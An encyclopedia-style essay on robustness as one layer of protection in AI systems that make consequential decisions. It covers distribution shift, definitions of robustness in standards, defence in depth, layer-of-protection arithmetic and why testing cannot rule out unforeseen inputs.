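# Robustness as a layer of protection in AI systems that make consequential decisions

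## What robustness, unforeseen inputs and protective layers are

Robustness is the ability of a system to keep behaving acceptably when its inputs or conditions differ from those its makers designed and trained it for. The term is old in engineering and has become central in artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems now steer cars, read medical scans and decide on loans in surroundings that no designer can describe in full. Some safety engineers also count robustness as a protective layer, one of several measures that can each stop a hazard from causing harm. The practice of combining such measures, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail, developed around nuclear reactors under the name defence in depth.

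### How a learned model meets the unfamiliar

AI systems that perceive or predict mostly rely on machine learning, which is where the need for robustness begins. The behaviour of a learned component is determined by data rather than by instructions, as in a classical program. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aircraft, rail and car industries, lists this among the basic differences that anyone certifying such a component must address.

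Take a model that reads chest scans. Its developers collect examples, each of which pairs an input x (the scan) with the right answer y (tumour or no tumour). The model is a function h with a large number of adjustable values inside it. A loss function L scores how far the model's answer h(x) lies from y. Training adjusts the values so as to make the average loss over the m examples as small as possible:

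average loss = (1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

This procedure does not determine what the model should do with a scan unlike all m examples, but the model returns an answer anyway. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) describes several ways in which a low average loss can mislead. The examples may come from a different population than the one the model later serves. Even if they come from the right population, they may include no examples from its rare regions, and the model's answers there depend on assumptions built into the type of model rather than on evidence. A system that makes only a few decisions may also do much worse on those few than its long-run average. Finally, the loss is an abstract distance between two answers, which may not correspond to whether anyone was hurt.

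A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that is trained on data from Sweden and then drives in Australia, where kangaroos jump about. Developers usually test a model by measuring its accuracy on examples held back from training, but this will not reveal the problem because those examples also come from Sweden.

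Some shifts can be foreseen. A carmaker moving into Australia, for example, can find out beforehand that its cars will encounter kangaroos. An unforeseen input, in the strict sense, is an input of a kind that nobody listed, trained for or tested before deployment. Whether an input is unforeseen therefore depends partly on what the designers know. A kangaroo stops being unforeseen once an engineer lists it, even if the model still fails to recognise it. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) separates "known unknowns", which are uncertainties a system can reason about explicitly, from "unknown unknowns", which the system's models leave out altogether. Dietterich recalls a standing joke in AI research that a car engine will start only if there is fuel, a charged battery and no potato in the tail pipe.

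Designers respond by stating the conditions, such as places, speeds and weather, in which a system is meant to operate. These conditions make up its operational design domain (ODD). A robotaxi's ODD might be the surface streets of one city in the absence of snow. Engineers also use the ODD to identify conditions that could cause failures. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) use the ODD of a driverless regional train to derive the conditions that its camera-based track detector must withstand: sensor noise, bad light, dust or droplets on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects and geometric distortions of the image. They concede that it is hard to show that such a list is complete, so they require a separate search for weaknesses outside it. For example, a car restricted to dry roads in daylight could still encounter a mattress that has fallen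 off a lorry.

### Which decisions are consequential

A decision is consequential if an error in it can injure someone or make them lose something important, such as their health, liberty, money or job. Varshney and Alemzadeh similarly count an unwanted outcome as a harm only if its severity exceeds some threshold. They place surgical robots, self-driving cars, the power grid, medical treatment, loan approval and prison parole, for example, above the threshold, and most web advertising, media recommendation and spam filtering below it.

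The same software can make consequential decisions in one setting and minor ones in another. Tan and colleagues describe an automated essay scorer with small inaccuracies. Its errors have minor consequences on ungraded homework, but they can shift a pupil's ranking for the year on school assignments and keep someone out of university on a national exam.

Driving and lending both involve consequential decisions, but they allow different kinds of protection. A car can encounter more situations than anyone could list, though everybody agrees that a crash is bad. A loan decision has only two outcomes, but people may disagree about which errors matter because different errors hurt the lender and the applicant. A bank can also wait for an employee to review a difficult application, while a car at speed doesn't have time for this.

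### What the standards mean by robustness

The older definition of robustness comes from software engineering. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, quote it as the degree to which a component will "function correctly in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". Delseny and colleagues report a similar definition from DO-178C, the standard for software on board aircraft, as the extent to which a program will "continue to operate correctly despite abnormal inputs and conditions". Schnitzer and colleagues quote a different definition from ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary standard for AI, which describes robustness as the ability of AI systems to "maintain their level of performance, as intended by the developers, under any circumstances".

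These wordings differ in what a robust system must maintain. "Correctly" requires a specification to judge the software against. Aircraft engineers can write one. They state as requirements how the program must respond to an invalid value or an overflowing timer, review the code for a mechanism that does this, and develop test cases for it. Nobody has managed to write such a specification for recognising a pedestrian, which is why engineers turned to learning from data. "Performance" avoids this problem because it needs only a measurement. But the same vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines performance simply as a "measurable result", so under that wording a robust system need only maintain whatever its developers chose to measure.

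The definitions also differ in what the system has to withstand. An invalid input is a broken one, such as a reading from a dead sensor. A kangaroo is a valid image, and the older definition covers it only under a loose reading of a stressful environment. "Any circumstances" covers the kangaroo and everything else, a standard no machine can meet. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that a claim of robustness means little unless it specifies what must remain stable and under which disturbances. For a filter that picks harmless videos for children, the share of harmless videos among those it shows must remain stable. For a shoplifting detector, it may be the share of thieves it catches, even if that causes false alarms. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires an appropriate level of robustness from high-risk systems but, as Tamponi and colleagues point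 out, gives no metric or threshold for it.

Their advice to name the disturbances is sound for testing, but it doesn't cover unforeseen inputs, because nobody can name those in advance. Dietterich says a high-stakes system must be robust to five things: operator mistakes, badly specified goals, cyberattacks, errors in its model of the world, and aspects of the world that the model omits. He is most interested in the omissions, because they would remain even if engineers dealt with the other four.

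A system can also maintain its performance and become less safe. Suppose a detector finds 99% of pedestrians in both sunshine and fog. If the pedestrians it misses in fog are the ones directly in front of the car, the danger has grown even though performance has held. A system can also stay safe when it stops performing its task, as when a self-driving taxi can no longer make out the road in a dust storm, slows down and parks on the verge without hurting anybody. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is now revising, comes closest to capturing this difference between performance and safety. It starts from maintained performance and adds that a system in an unexpected setting should "perform in ways that minimize potential harms to people". That addition is what matters for robustness as a protection, and it is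 the reason to define robustness by acceptable behaviour.

Neural network researchers often use a narrower, mathematical definition of robustness. Delseny and colleagues define a network as locally robust at an input x, for a distance δ, if it gives the same output for every input x′ with ‖x − x′‖ < δ, where ‖x − x′‖ is some measure of the distance between the two inputs. Engineers can prove this property for some networks, but it is a limited guide to safety. It covers only inputs close to those one already has, and a picture of a kangaroo is far from every Swedish photograph. It also doesn't require the output to be correct, so a network that answers "no tumour" to every scan is locally robust everywhere.

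Several related terms overlap with robustness. The table follows NIST's definitions for every term except robustness, and applies each term to the scan reader.

| Property | Meaning | The scan reader lacks it if |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Closeness of the outputs to the true values | it misses many tumours on ordinary scans |
| Reliability | Performance as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions | it breaks down every few days in ordinary use |
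| Robustness | Acceptable behaviour on inputs or in conditions unlike the expected ones | it calls tumours healthy, without warning, when the hospital buys a new scanner |
| Resilience | Return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event | it is still out of action weeks after a power failure |
| Security | Protection against attacks, and recovery from them | an intruder can alter the images it receives |

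A system can have one of these properties and lack another. NIST notes that accuracy and robustness can conflict, so a developer who optimizes a model for accuracy on ordinary scans may make it perform worse on unusual ones. Sources also disagree on where one property ends and another begins. ISO/IEC (2023) reports a quality model in which robustness is part of reliability, although reliability in NIST's sense applies under given conditions and robustness matters most outside them. Tan and colleagues include recovery in robustness, giving the example of a four-legged robot that misses a step on a staircase and regains its footing, which others would call resilience. An image altered to fool a classifier is a security problem because an attacker made it, and also a robustness problem because it can make the model fail.

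### Three hard cases

A man stands on the pavement in a shirt with a stop sign on the front. A driverless car detects the sign and brakes. The older definition of robustness doesn't fit this case well, because the image is valid and the camera is clean. The detector's performance hasn't dropped either, since there really is a stop sign in the picture. The car's mistake is to obey the sign, and whether that matters depends on how the car acts. If it slows gently on an empty street, the mistake delays it by a few seconds. If it brakes hard on a fast road, the driver behind may run into it. The robustness of a car therefore differs from the robustness of its classifier, because a correct detection can lead to a crash and a wrong one can have no effect.

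A self-driving car loses confidence in its sensors while crossing a railway line and stops, as its designers specified. Stopping is its fallback, meaning whatever takes over when the main system fails or becomes unreliable. Engineers call a condition in which the remaining risk is acceptable a safe state, and vehicle standards call it a minimal risk condition. Varshney and Alemzadeh use the related phrase "safe fail" for a system that remains safe when its intended operation fails, and cite electrical fuses and the dead man's switch on a train. Standing still is nearly always safe for a train, but for a car it depends on the place, and stopping on the tracks is about the worst thing it can do. The fallback works as planned, but the car as a whole is not robust. A better plan would have the car clear the crossing first, but that requires some of the same perception that the car has just judged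 unreliable.

The loan model's failure is harder to notice. It refuses every applicant who resembles nobody in the bank's records, such as a recent immigrant or someone back from ten years abroad, and the bank may well regard this as caution. Suppose one applicant in a hundred is unusual in this way, and seven in ten of them would have repaid. Refusing them all adds only 0.7 percentage points to the model's overall error rate, which would hardly show in a report on average accuracy, but the model is wrong about 70% of the unusual applicants. Refusal is itself a consequential decision that moves the harm from the bank to the applicant, so it is not a safe default. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe an alternative called the reject option, in which the model signals that it cannot give a reliable prediction and a person decides whether to lend.

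Someone therefore has to define "acceptably" for each system by specifying who bears the error and where the system will be when it happens. This is a weakness compared with the mathematical definition, but the railway crossing and the refused applicants count as failures only under this one.

### Protective layers

The phrase "defence in depth" comes from warfare, where a defender holds several successive lines instead of relying on one. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency, traces how nuclear engineers adopted the idea. They began by placing several physical barriers between the radioactive material and the outside world. The barriers themselves needed protection, so the engineers added levels of protection around them, initially three. The core melt at Three Mile Island in 1979 drew attention to severe accidents and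 to the people in the control room, and the Chernobyl accident in 1986 to safety culture and emergency planning outside the plant. The resulting scheme has five levels, each of which comes into play if the one before it fails.

| Level | Objective | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Conservative design, high quality in building and running the plant |
| 2 | Bring abnormal operation under control and detect failures | Control, limiting and protection systems, surveillance |
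| 3 | Control the accidents for which the designers planned | Engineered safety features, accident procedures |
| 4 | Control severe conditions and limit their consequences | Additional measures, accident management |
| 5 | Reduce the radiological harm from a large release | Emergency response outside the plant |

ASNR, the French nuclear regulator, lists shelter, iodine tablets, evacuation and restrictions on water and farm produce as measures for the last level. The scheme gives priority to prevention because a plant becomes less predictable the further it departs from normal operation, and late measures are generally less effective than early ones.

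The best-known picture of this idea is the Swiss cheese model, which the British psychologist James Reason described in the *British Medical Journal* in 2000. Each layer of defence is a slice of cheese, and its holes are its weaknesses. Some holes come from slips by the people operating the system, and others from decisions by designers or managers that lie dormant for years. The holes open, close and move. An accident happens when those in every slice briefly line up. The model shows why an imperfect layer is still worth having. It doesn't show how often the holes will line up, and drawing the layers as separate slices can make them look more independent than they are.

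A measure counts as a separate layer only if it can stop the hazard by itself and still works when the measures before it have failed. Many things that improve safety do not qualify. The IAEA, for example, treats quality assurance and safety culture as prerequisites for all five levels of its nuclear scheme, not as further levels. In an AI system, a confidence score is not a layer if no person or process acts on it, because it cannot stop a hazard. A layer need not be a separate piece of equipment, since level 1 of the nuclear scheme consists of the quality of the plant itself.

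The requirement to work after an earlier failure is the harder one to meet. The IAEA calls the independence of the levels a key element and warns that fires, floods and earthquakes can both start an accident and disable the means of coping with it, which engineers call common-cause failure. Later IAEA guidance on small reactors also stresses redundancy (spare copies) and diversity (different routes to the same end). For a few events, no independent layers are feasible. If the steel vessel around the reactor core burst suddenly, little else could protect against the consequences, so engineers strengthen the vessel itself by choosing its materials with care, inspecting it regularly and adding margin to the design.

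Whether two measures are separate also depends on the hazard. Suppose a car has two vision models, written by different teams, that read the same camera. If one model has a programming error, the other is a second layer of protection, but the two count as only one layer against mud on the lens because it degrades the image they both use.

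## The argument for counting robustness as a layer

The argument for including robustness among the protective layers has four premises:

1. Deployed systems will meet unforeseen inputs, and testing cannot rule them out.
2. Designers can make a model behave more safely even on inputs that nobody foresaw.
3. Detectors, fallbacks and people will miss some of the model's failures.
4. Layers that fail for different reasons reduce risk together far more than any one of them does alone.

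The conclusion is that designers should build robustness as one layer and should not rely on it as the only one.

The argument depends on all four assumptions. If engineers could find every troublesome input by testing, they could fix the model before release. If no method of design or training improved a model's behaviour on unforeseen inputs, engineers could not add robustness as a layer. If a fallback caught every failure, robustness would be useful but not necessary. If all the layers failed on the same inputs, they would protect no better than one. The argument also depends on an unstated assumption about cost, because a developer who spends money on robustness cannot spend it on a better fallback.

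Premise 2 is deliberately weak. It requires only that models can become safer on unforeseen inputs, and a safer model will still fail on some of them. This is why the conclusion includes a warning against relying on robustness alone.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives reasons for the first three premises. To illustrate unforeseen inputs, it notes that even a stop sign comes in endless variants. The sign may be tilted, half hidden or displayed on an LED board, and a driver should ignore one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. The paper also cites the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading systems overreacted to odd market conditions and to one another, wiping out a trillion dollars of share value within minutes. Its support for the claim that models can improve is mainly a proposal for research into making systems more robust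 by giving them more experience of unusual situations, including simulated ones. It has more direct evidence that detectors miss things, since in 2021 detectors for large images still could not reliably flag random noise as abnormal. Too many false alarms cause a different problem, because operators stop paying attention.

### Safety against what nobody has listed

The idea of protecting a system against unnamed causes is much older than machine learning. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) explains it with decision theory's distinction between risk and uncertainty. Under risk, the probabilities are known, as they are at a roulette table, while under uncertainty they are unknown or only roughly known, and sometimes the possible outcomes are unknown too. Unforeseen inputs fall under uncertainty, since nobody can estimate the probability of an event that nobody has thought of.

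Engineers have long dealt with uncertainty by building in reserves. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can bear twice the greatest load its designers expect. According to the standard accounts that Hansson summarises, the extra strength compensates for five things: heavier loads than expected, worse materials than expected, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Engineers can sometimes put probabilities on the loads and materials. They can hardly do so for the other three, because a calculation cannot correct for the possibility that it is wrong, but the extra strength helps with those too.

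This is the best precedent for premise 2, but it has a limit. Hansson notes that a safety factor usually protects against one particular mechanism, so a beam may need one factor for bending out of shape and another for fatigue. Similarly, a vision model that copes well with fog may still fail when it encounters a kangaroo.

In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) sorted 24 principles from the safety engineering literature into four categories. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) looked for a counterpart to each category in learned models. He defined safety as reducing both the risk of harmful events and the uncertainty about them, and argued that ordinary training, which minimises average loss, deals only with the risk.

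| Category | Example from engineering | Varshney's counterpart in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design: exclude the hazard | An airship without hydrogen | Models that people can interpret; no input variables that lack a causal link to the outcome |
| Safety reserves: allow for more than the expected load | A bridge that bears twice the expected load | Training for the worst case over a range of conditions |
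| Safe fail: remain safe when the intended operation fails | A fuse, or a safety valve on a boiler | A model that declines to predict and hands the case to a person |
| Procedural safeguards: measures outside the core design | Audits, training, posted warnings | Software that guides and warns its users; open code and data |

Varshney and Alemzadeh describe how some of these protections worked in an IBM project to predict which employees would resign within six months. Because the team insisted on rules that people could read, it discovered that a few of the predictive variables came from the contracts of staff at a company IBM had acquired. Those contracts bound people to stay for a fixed period, a pattern that would not continue. The data also included an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without promotion and resembled nobody else. The model had no real basis for predicting whether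 that employee would resign, so the team had a person examine such cases.

Safety reserves have a mathematical form. Let θ stand for whatever the designer does not know about the conditions of use, such as which scanner a hospital will buy. R(h, θ) is the expected loss of model h under those conditions, and R\*(θ) is the loss of the best model that one could have built had θ been known. The designer chooses h to make one of these quantities small:

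max over θ of R(h, θ) / R\*(θ)  or  max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R\*(θ)]

The ratio corresponds to a safety factor and the difference to a safety margin. Suppose the lowest achievable error rate is 2% on a hospital's old scanner and 4% on a new one. Model A has error rates of 2% and 12% on the two machines, and model B has 4% and 6%. If nine scans in ten come from the old scanner, A has the better average, 3.0% against 4.2%, and ordinary training would favour it. But A's error rate on the new scanner is 8 percentage points above the lowest achievable, while B's is only 2 points above it on either machine. A designer who wanted a reserve would choose B and accept more errors on the old scanner.

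This method's weakness is that somebody has to specify the range of θ. If the hospital buys a kind of scanner outside that range, the formula guarantees nothing. The method turns some uncertainty into a problem that engineers can solve, but it does not help with unforeseen inputs unless preparing for a wide range of known conditions also helps with unknown ones.

Researchers have not settled where robustness belongs among the four categories. Varshney discusses robustness to distribution shift under inherently safe design, but his worst-case formulas for safety reserves serve the same purpose. In *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) consider inherently safe AI a distant prospect. They class robustness as a safety margin and put error detection under safe fail. They define the margin as the difference between a model's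 performance in training and its performance in the open world. This reverses the engineering usage, in which a margin is spare capacity, such as a bridge's extra strength, and a larger one is better. A model that found only 70% of pedestrians both in training and on the road would have no margin in their sense, the best possible result, but would still be dangerous. A later survey by some of the same researchers, *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021), replaces the term with a clearer description, enhancing performance and robustness.

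Both papers separate robustness from error detection, with good reason. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare distinguish passive safeguards, which maintain safety by their presence, from active ones, which work only after something has detected the problem. A fallback triggered by an alarm is active. A robust model is closer to a passive safeguard because it can handle a strange input acceptably without recognising it as strange. The comparison is imperfect because passive safeguards normally rely on physical principles, while a learned model relies only on its training.

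Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, add an argument from the limits of conventional risk analysis. An analyst normally lists the possible adverse events, estimates the yearly frequency fᵢ and the consequence cᵢ of each, and adds them up:

R = Σ fᵢcᵢ

A risk assessment that sums over listed events omits any event nobody listed, however terrible it would be. Gutfraind and Bier argue that robustness spares engineers from determining in advance exactly how people will use a system. Lift designers, for example, include a factor of safety so that an unexpected load is unlikely to do damage, and they do not need to know what the passengers will carry. Gutfraind and Bier are concerned with software built on large language models, where a complete list of uses is even less realistic. They concede that probabilistic methods may reduce risk at lower cost once enough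 data exists. Under their argument, designers must still decide what counts as acceptable behaviour, but they do not have to list every situation in which the system must show it.

### The risk equation and its notional multiplication sign

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, place robustness in a formula from general risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

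Hazard is how severe and how common a source of danger is. Exposure is how much people or property come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily that contact damages them. A motorist can reduce the hazard of a crash by driving more slowly, the exposure by choosing safer roads and the vulnerability by wearing a seat belt. In Hendrycks and Mazeika's account of AI, robustness is meant to reduce vulnerability and monitoring to reduce exposure. Alignment, the effort to give models acceptable goals, is meant to reduce the hazard that the model itself poses.

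They call the equation notional and say that "×" "merely indicates interaction", so it can't be used to calculate an accident rate. Halving a car's vulnerability, for example, need not halve its risk. The equation also gives no grounds for ranking robustness above monitoring.

Security analysts have found that taking such a product literally can mislead. The US National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) examined a similar formula, threat × vulnerability × consequence. It found the formula suitable for floods, where analysts have river records and can estimate the probability that a levee will fail at a given water level. For terrorism, it was "not an adequate calculation tool", because the three factors are interdependent and a change in one feeds back into the others. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat ×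 Vulnerability × Consequence”*, had already objected that the formula ignores correlations between its factors and that its scores cannot show how best to allocate defences.

Unless an attacker is involved, no intelligent planner is behind unforeseen inputs, but feedback can still occur. The National Research Council mentions that better flood protection encourages people to build on the flood plain, which increases the damage when the protection fails. Hansson cites drivers who went faster or braked later once they had better brakes. Similarly, a company with a more robust robotaxi may run it in heavier rain. The car's vulnerability goes down and its exposure goes up, and the equation can't determine which change is larger.

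The equation implies that risk falls if robustness lowers vulnerability while hazard and exposure stay the same. Estimating how far it falls requires real probabilities.

### The calculation with two layers

Suppose a driverless car meets an unforeseen input once in 10,000 hours of driving. The model mishandles 10% of these inputs, and the fallback misses 10% of those that the model has mishandled. The rate of harmful events is then

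1/10,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1/1,000,000 per hour,

or one in a million hours. Here "×" is ordinary multiplication. The product is exact as long as the fallback's 10% refers to inputs that the model has already mishandled. A miss rate measured on other inputs may be too optimistic, since whatever confused the model may also confuse the fallback.

| Version of the car | Model mishandles | Fallback misses | Hours per harmful event |
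|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 10% | – | 100,000 |
| Both layers | 10% | 10% | 1,000,000 |
| Model ten times better | 1% | 10% | 10,000,000 |
| Fallback ten times better | 10% | 1% | 10,000,000 |
| Both ten times better | 1% | 1% | 100,000,000 |

A fleet of 1,000 such cars, each driving ten hours a day, would encounter one unforeseen input a day. With both layers in their original form, the fleet would cause harm about once every 100 days. A tenfold improvement in either layer would extend that to 1,000 days.

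Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 90% is one nine and 99% is two. Nines add when failure probabilities multiply, which is why the two layers in the example, with one nine each, together handle 99% of unforeseen inputs without harm. Premise 4 is largely the observation that a developer who finds it much harder to take a model from 90% to 99% than to reach 90% can get the same result by building a second 90% layer.

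The same arithmetic gives robustness no priority over the fallback. If a better fallback costs less than a better model, the developer should improve the fallback first. But the calculation omits the dangers of using the fallback, such as those of an abrupt stop in traffic. Making the model ten times better would reduce use of the fallback from once in 100,000 hours to once in a million, whereas improving the fallback would not change how often it is used.

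Chemical engineers routinely use this kind of calculation, which they call layer of protection analysis. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, works through an example based on the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, which happened after a petrol tank was overfilled. In the example, staff connect a ship to the wrong tank in one of every 200 transfers, and there are 50 transfers a year, so the mistake happens 0.25 times a year. Three layers can prevent an overflow: a high-level alarm, a check by another worker and an automatic cut-off. Chambers gives each a failure probability of 0.1, so this mistake would cause one overflow in 4,000 years. If the tank's level gauge has failed, however, he does not count the alarm as a layer, because it relies on the same gauge.

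Chambers, who works for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, also warns against analysing only the worst cause of an accident, because every cause adds to the total risk. A typical study of this kind lists three to five causes. A car on public roads has no comparable list, and the figure of one unforeseen input in 10,000 hours would be a guess until the car had driven for a long time. The calculation illustrates why layers help, but it can't by itself show that a particular car is safe enough.

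### Rival strategies

Many engineers would object that designers should try to remove a hazard before adding layers of protection against it. In his 1977 lecture "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz proposed eliminating hazards where feasible instead of managing them with safety systems and procedures, according to the American chemical engineering magazine CEP (2012). Ellis, in *Making Facilities Safer by Design*, supports this by observing that accidents normally involve the failure of several protective barriers. On this view, a designer who adds another barrier is repeating a method that has already fallen short.

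This strategy works best against unforeseen inputs, because it does not depend on anyone predicting them. A shuttle that never exceeds walking pace is unlikely to kill anyone, whatever it fails to recognise, and a bank that does not let a model refuse loans need not worry about how the model treats unusual applicants. Hansson also recommends minimising inherent dangers first. But the hazard is often part of what people want from the system. A car that is useful on a motorway has to move fast enough to kill, so some hazard remains for the layers to deal with.

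Narrowing the task is a milder version of the same idea. *Inherently Safer Design* (2011), a paper from a process safety congress, notes that a safer design can make the initiating event less frequent without adding or improving layers. In the two-layer example, a robotaxi company might confine its cars to streets where unforeseen inputs arrive once in 100,000 hours. This would help exactly as much as a tenfold improvement in the model or the fallback, if the layers performed as well on the remaining inputs. It may also be much easier to achieve. Narrow tasks are also easier to verify. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues note that the obstacles to proving a large image model correct do not arise for simple models that read a few sensor values.

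Limiting where its cars drive may well be the best first investment for a company that can choose its streets. Unforeseen inputs will still occur, because the operator controls where the car goes but not what it encounters there. Some services also can't narrow their task without failing the people they serve. An emergency department, for example, can't turn away patients with unusual symptoms.

The most technical alternative is to perfect one component. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a system with two channels, either of which can bring it to a safe state. Channel A is complex and merely reliable. Channel B is so simple, and engineers have analysed it so thoroughly, that they can plausibly claim it is perfect. With two ordinary channels, engineers cannot just multiply the failure probabilities, because the channels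 may fail on the same occasions. With a possibly perfect channel they can obtain a cautious upper limit, which Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, summarise as follows:

P(system fails when needed) ≤ P(A fails when needed) × P(B is not perfect)

If A fails on 10% of demands and there is a 1% chance that B contains a flaw, the system fails on at most 0.1% of demands. This limit is a serious challenge to the argument for robustness because it does not assume that layers fail for different reasons, which is the most doubtful part of premise 4. A developer might reasonably put the money into a small, thoroughly checked channel and leave the large model as it is.

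But the limit still includes A's failure probability, so making A more robust lowers the limit. B also has to be simple enough to analyse completely, which is plausible for a device that cuts the power above a certain speed, but far less so for one that must recognise a child behind a parked van. And engineers can only check B against the requirements they have written down, which may omit circumstances nobody foresaw.

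Hansson argues that one excellent component doesn't make the others unnecessary. The *Titanic* had sixteen watertight compartments, four of which could flood without danger, and lifeboats for only about half the people on board. Hansson imagines that a shipbuilder now presents a convincing design for an unsinkable ship, and that an analysis puts the cost of lifeboats at more than a billion dollars per life saved. He would still keep the lifeboats, because the analysis may be wrong.

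Taken without limit, this reasoning would justify a second set of lifeboats and then a third, even if the money could save more lives elsewhere. The argument is most persuasive when the extra layer does not depend on the assumptions that may be mistaken. Lifeboats float even if the engineers were wrong about the hull. Similarly, a robust model is valuable in a car whose fallback seems flawless, if the model can handle situations that the fallback's designers were wrong about.

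## Why unforeseen inputs cannot be tested away

Deployed systems will meet unforeseen inputs, and testing cannot rule them out. Engineers can test a system in its real surroundings or in situations they design, usually in a simulator. Real-world testing can turn up situations nobody thought of, but it is too slow to measure rare failures. Simulation is much faster, but it covers only situations somebody knew how to describe.

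### Known and unknown unknowns

A program that diagnoses infections from a list illustrates Dietterich's distinction between known and unknown unknowns. Uncertainty about which listed infection a patient has is a known unknown, and the program can give each candidate a probability. A disease missing from the list is an unknown unknown, and if a patient has it, the program will divide its confidence among wrong answers.

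Designers can't escape this by building a complete model. AI researchers call the impossibility of listing every precondition of an action the qualification problem, and the impossibility of listing every consequence the ramification problem. Dietterich adds that a complete model would be undesirable even if it were possible, because of a rough rule from the theory of machine learning:

error rate ∝ model complexity / amount of training data

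A model ten times as complex needs about ten times as much data to be equally accurate, so a model of everything would need an enormous amount. This suggests that every AI system will have to act without a complete and correct model of the world.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) applies the terms "known unknown" and "unknown unknown" to the examples that a learned component receives. A new example is a known unknown if it is so similar to a labelled one that engineers can work out its label automatically. For example, a mirrored photograph of a pedestrian still shows a pedestrian. All other new examples are unknown unknowns. The paper suggests that developers could argue that nearly all the cases that matter for safety fall outside this second group. But to support that argument, they would need to know how often a car meets something unlike all their examples,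 which is what they are uncertain about.

Carmakers use a related scheme from ISO 21448, an international standard about cars that behave dangerously even though nothing has broken. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that incomplete requirements or the system's technical limits cause such behaviour, but only when some circumstance triggers it. The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know of them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour.

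| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the car follows a lorry on a dry road | Area 2: low sun blinds the camera, as the developers have found out |
| Unknown | Area 4: the car correctly avoids a strange trailer that nobody tested | Area 3: the car fails to see a strange trailer that nobody tested |

Testing can move a scenario from area 3 to area 2 by revealing it, and a repair can then move it to area 1. If the car is robust enough to handle the strange trailer without a repair, the scenario belongs in area 4, and the developers may never learn that it exists.

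Area 3, the unknown hazardous scenarios, is the hardest for developers to deal with. They can examine known hazardous scenarios individually, but *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that they have to use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, and a single common scenario may cause more harm than a thousand rare ones. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but provides no way to measure how many hazardous scenarios there are or how often they occur.

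### How much testing a rare failure requires

A major advantage of statistical testing is that a car's test record reflects unforeseen inputs, because the car encounters them on real roads at their natural rate. The difficulty is that this testing requires a lot of driving.

Let p be the probability of failure in one trial, such as an hour of driving. If the trials are independent and the conditions stay the same, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

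(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 hours without a failure, for example, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 hours.

In a talk at Arizona State University, *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, Dietterich (2025) gives one death in 100 million hours as an acceptable risk for a self-driving lorry on a freeway. Showing that lorries meet this standard would take about 300 million hours of driving without a death. A thousand lorries driving day and night would need 34 years to do this, and a single death during that time would raise the requirement to about 470 million hours.

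*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, contains the best-known calculation of this kind and uses a more lenient target, the death rate on American roads of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they do no worse, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would take about 12.5 years to do this. The total is 11 million hours of driving, far less than for Dietterich's lorry, because the average American driver causes deaths much more often than once in 100 million hours.

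A record with no deaths only shows that the death rate is below some limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the rate itself to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Less serious harms are easier to measure because they are more common. Americans report 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car does no worse than human drivers.

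Aviation has stricter targets, and its engineers recognised the problem long before there were self-driving cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight program with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A program that just met this target would fail on average about once in 10 billion hours, so waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

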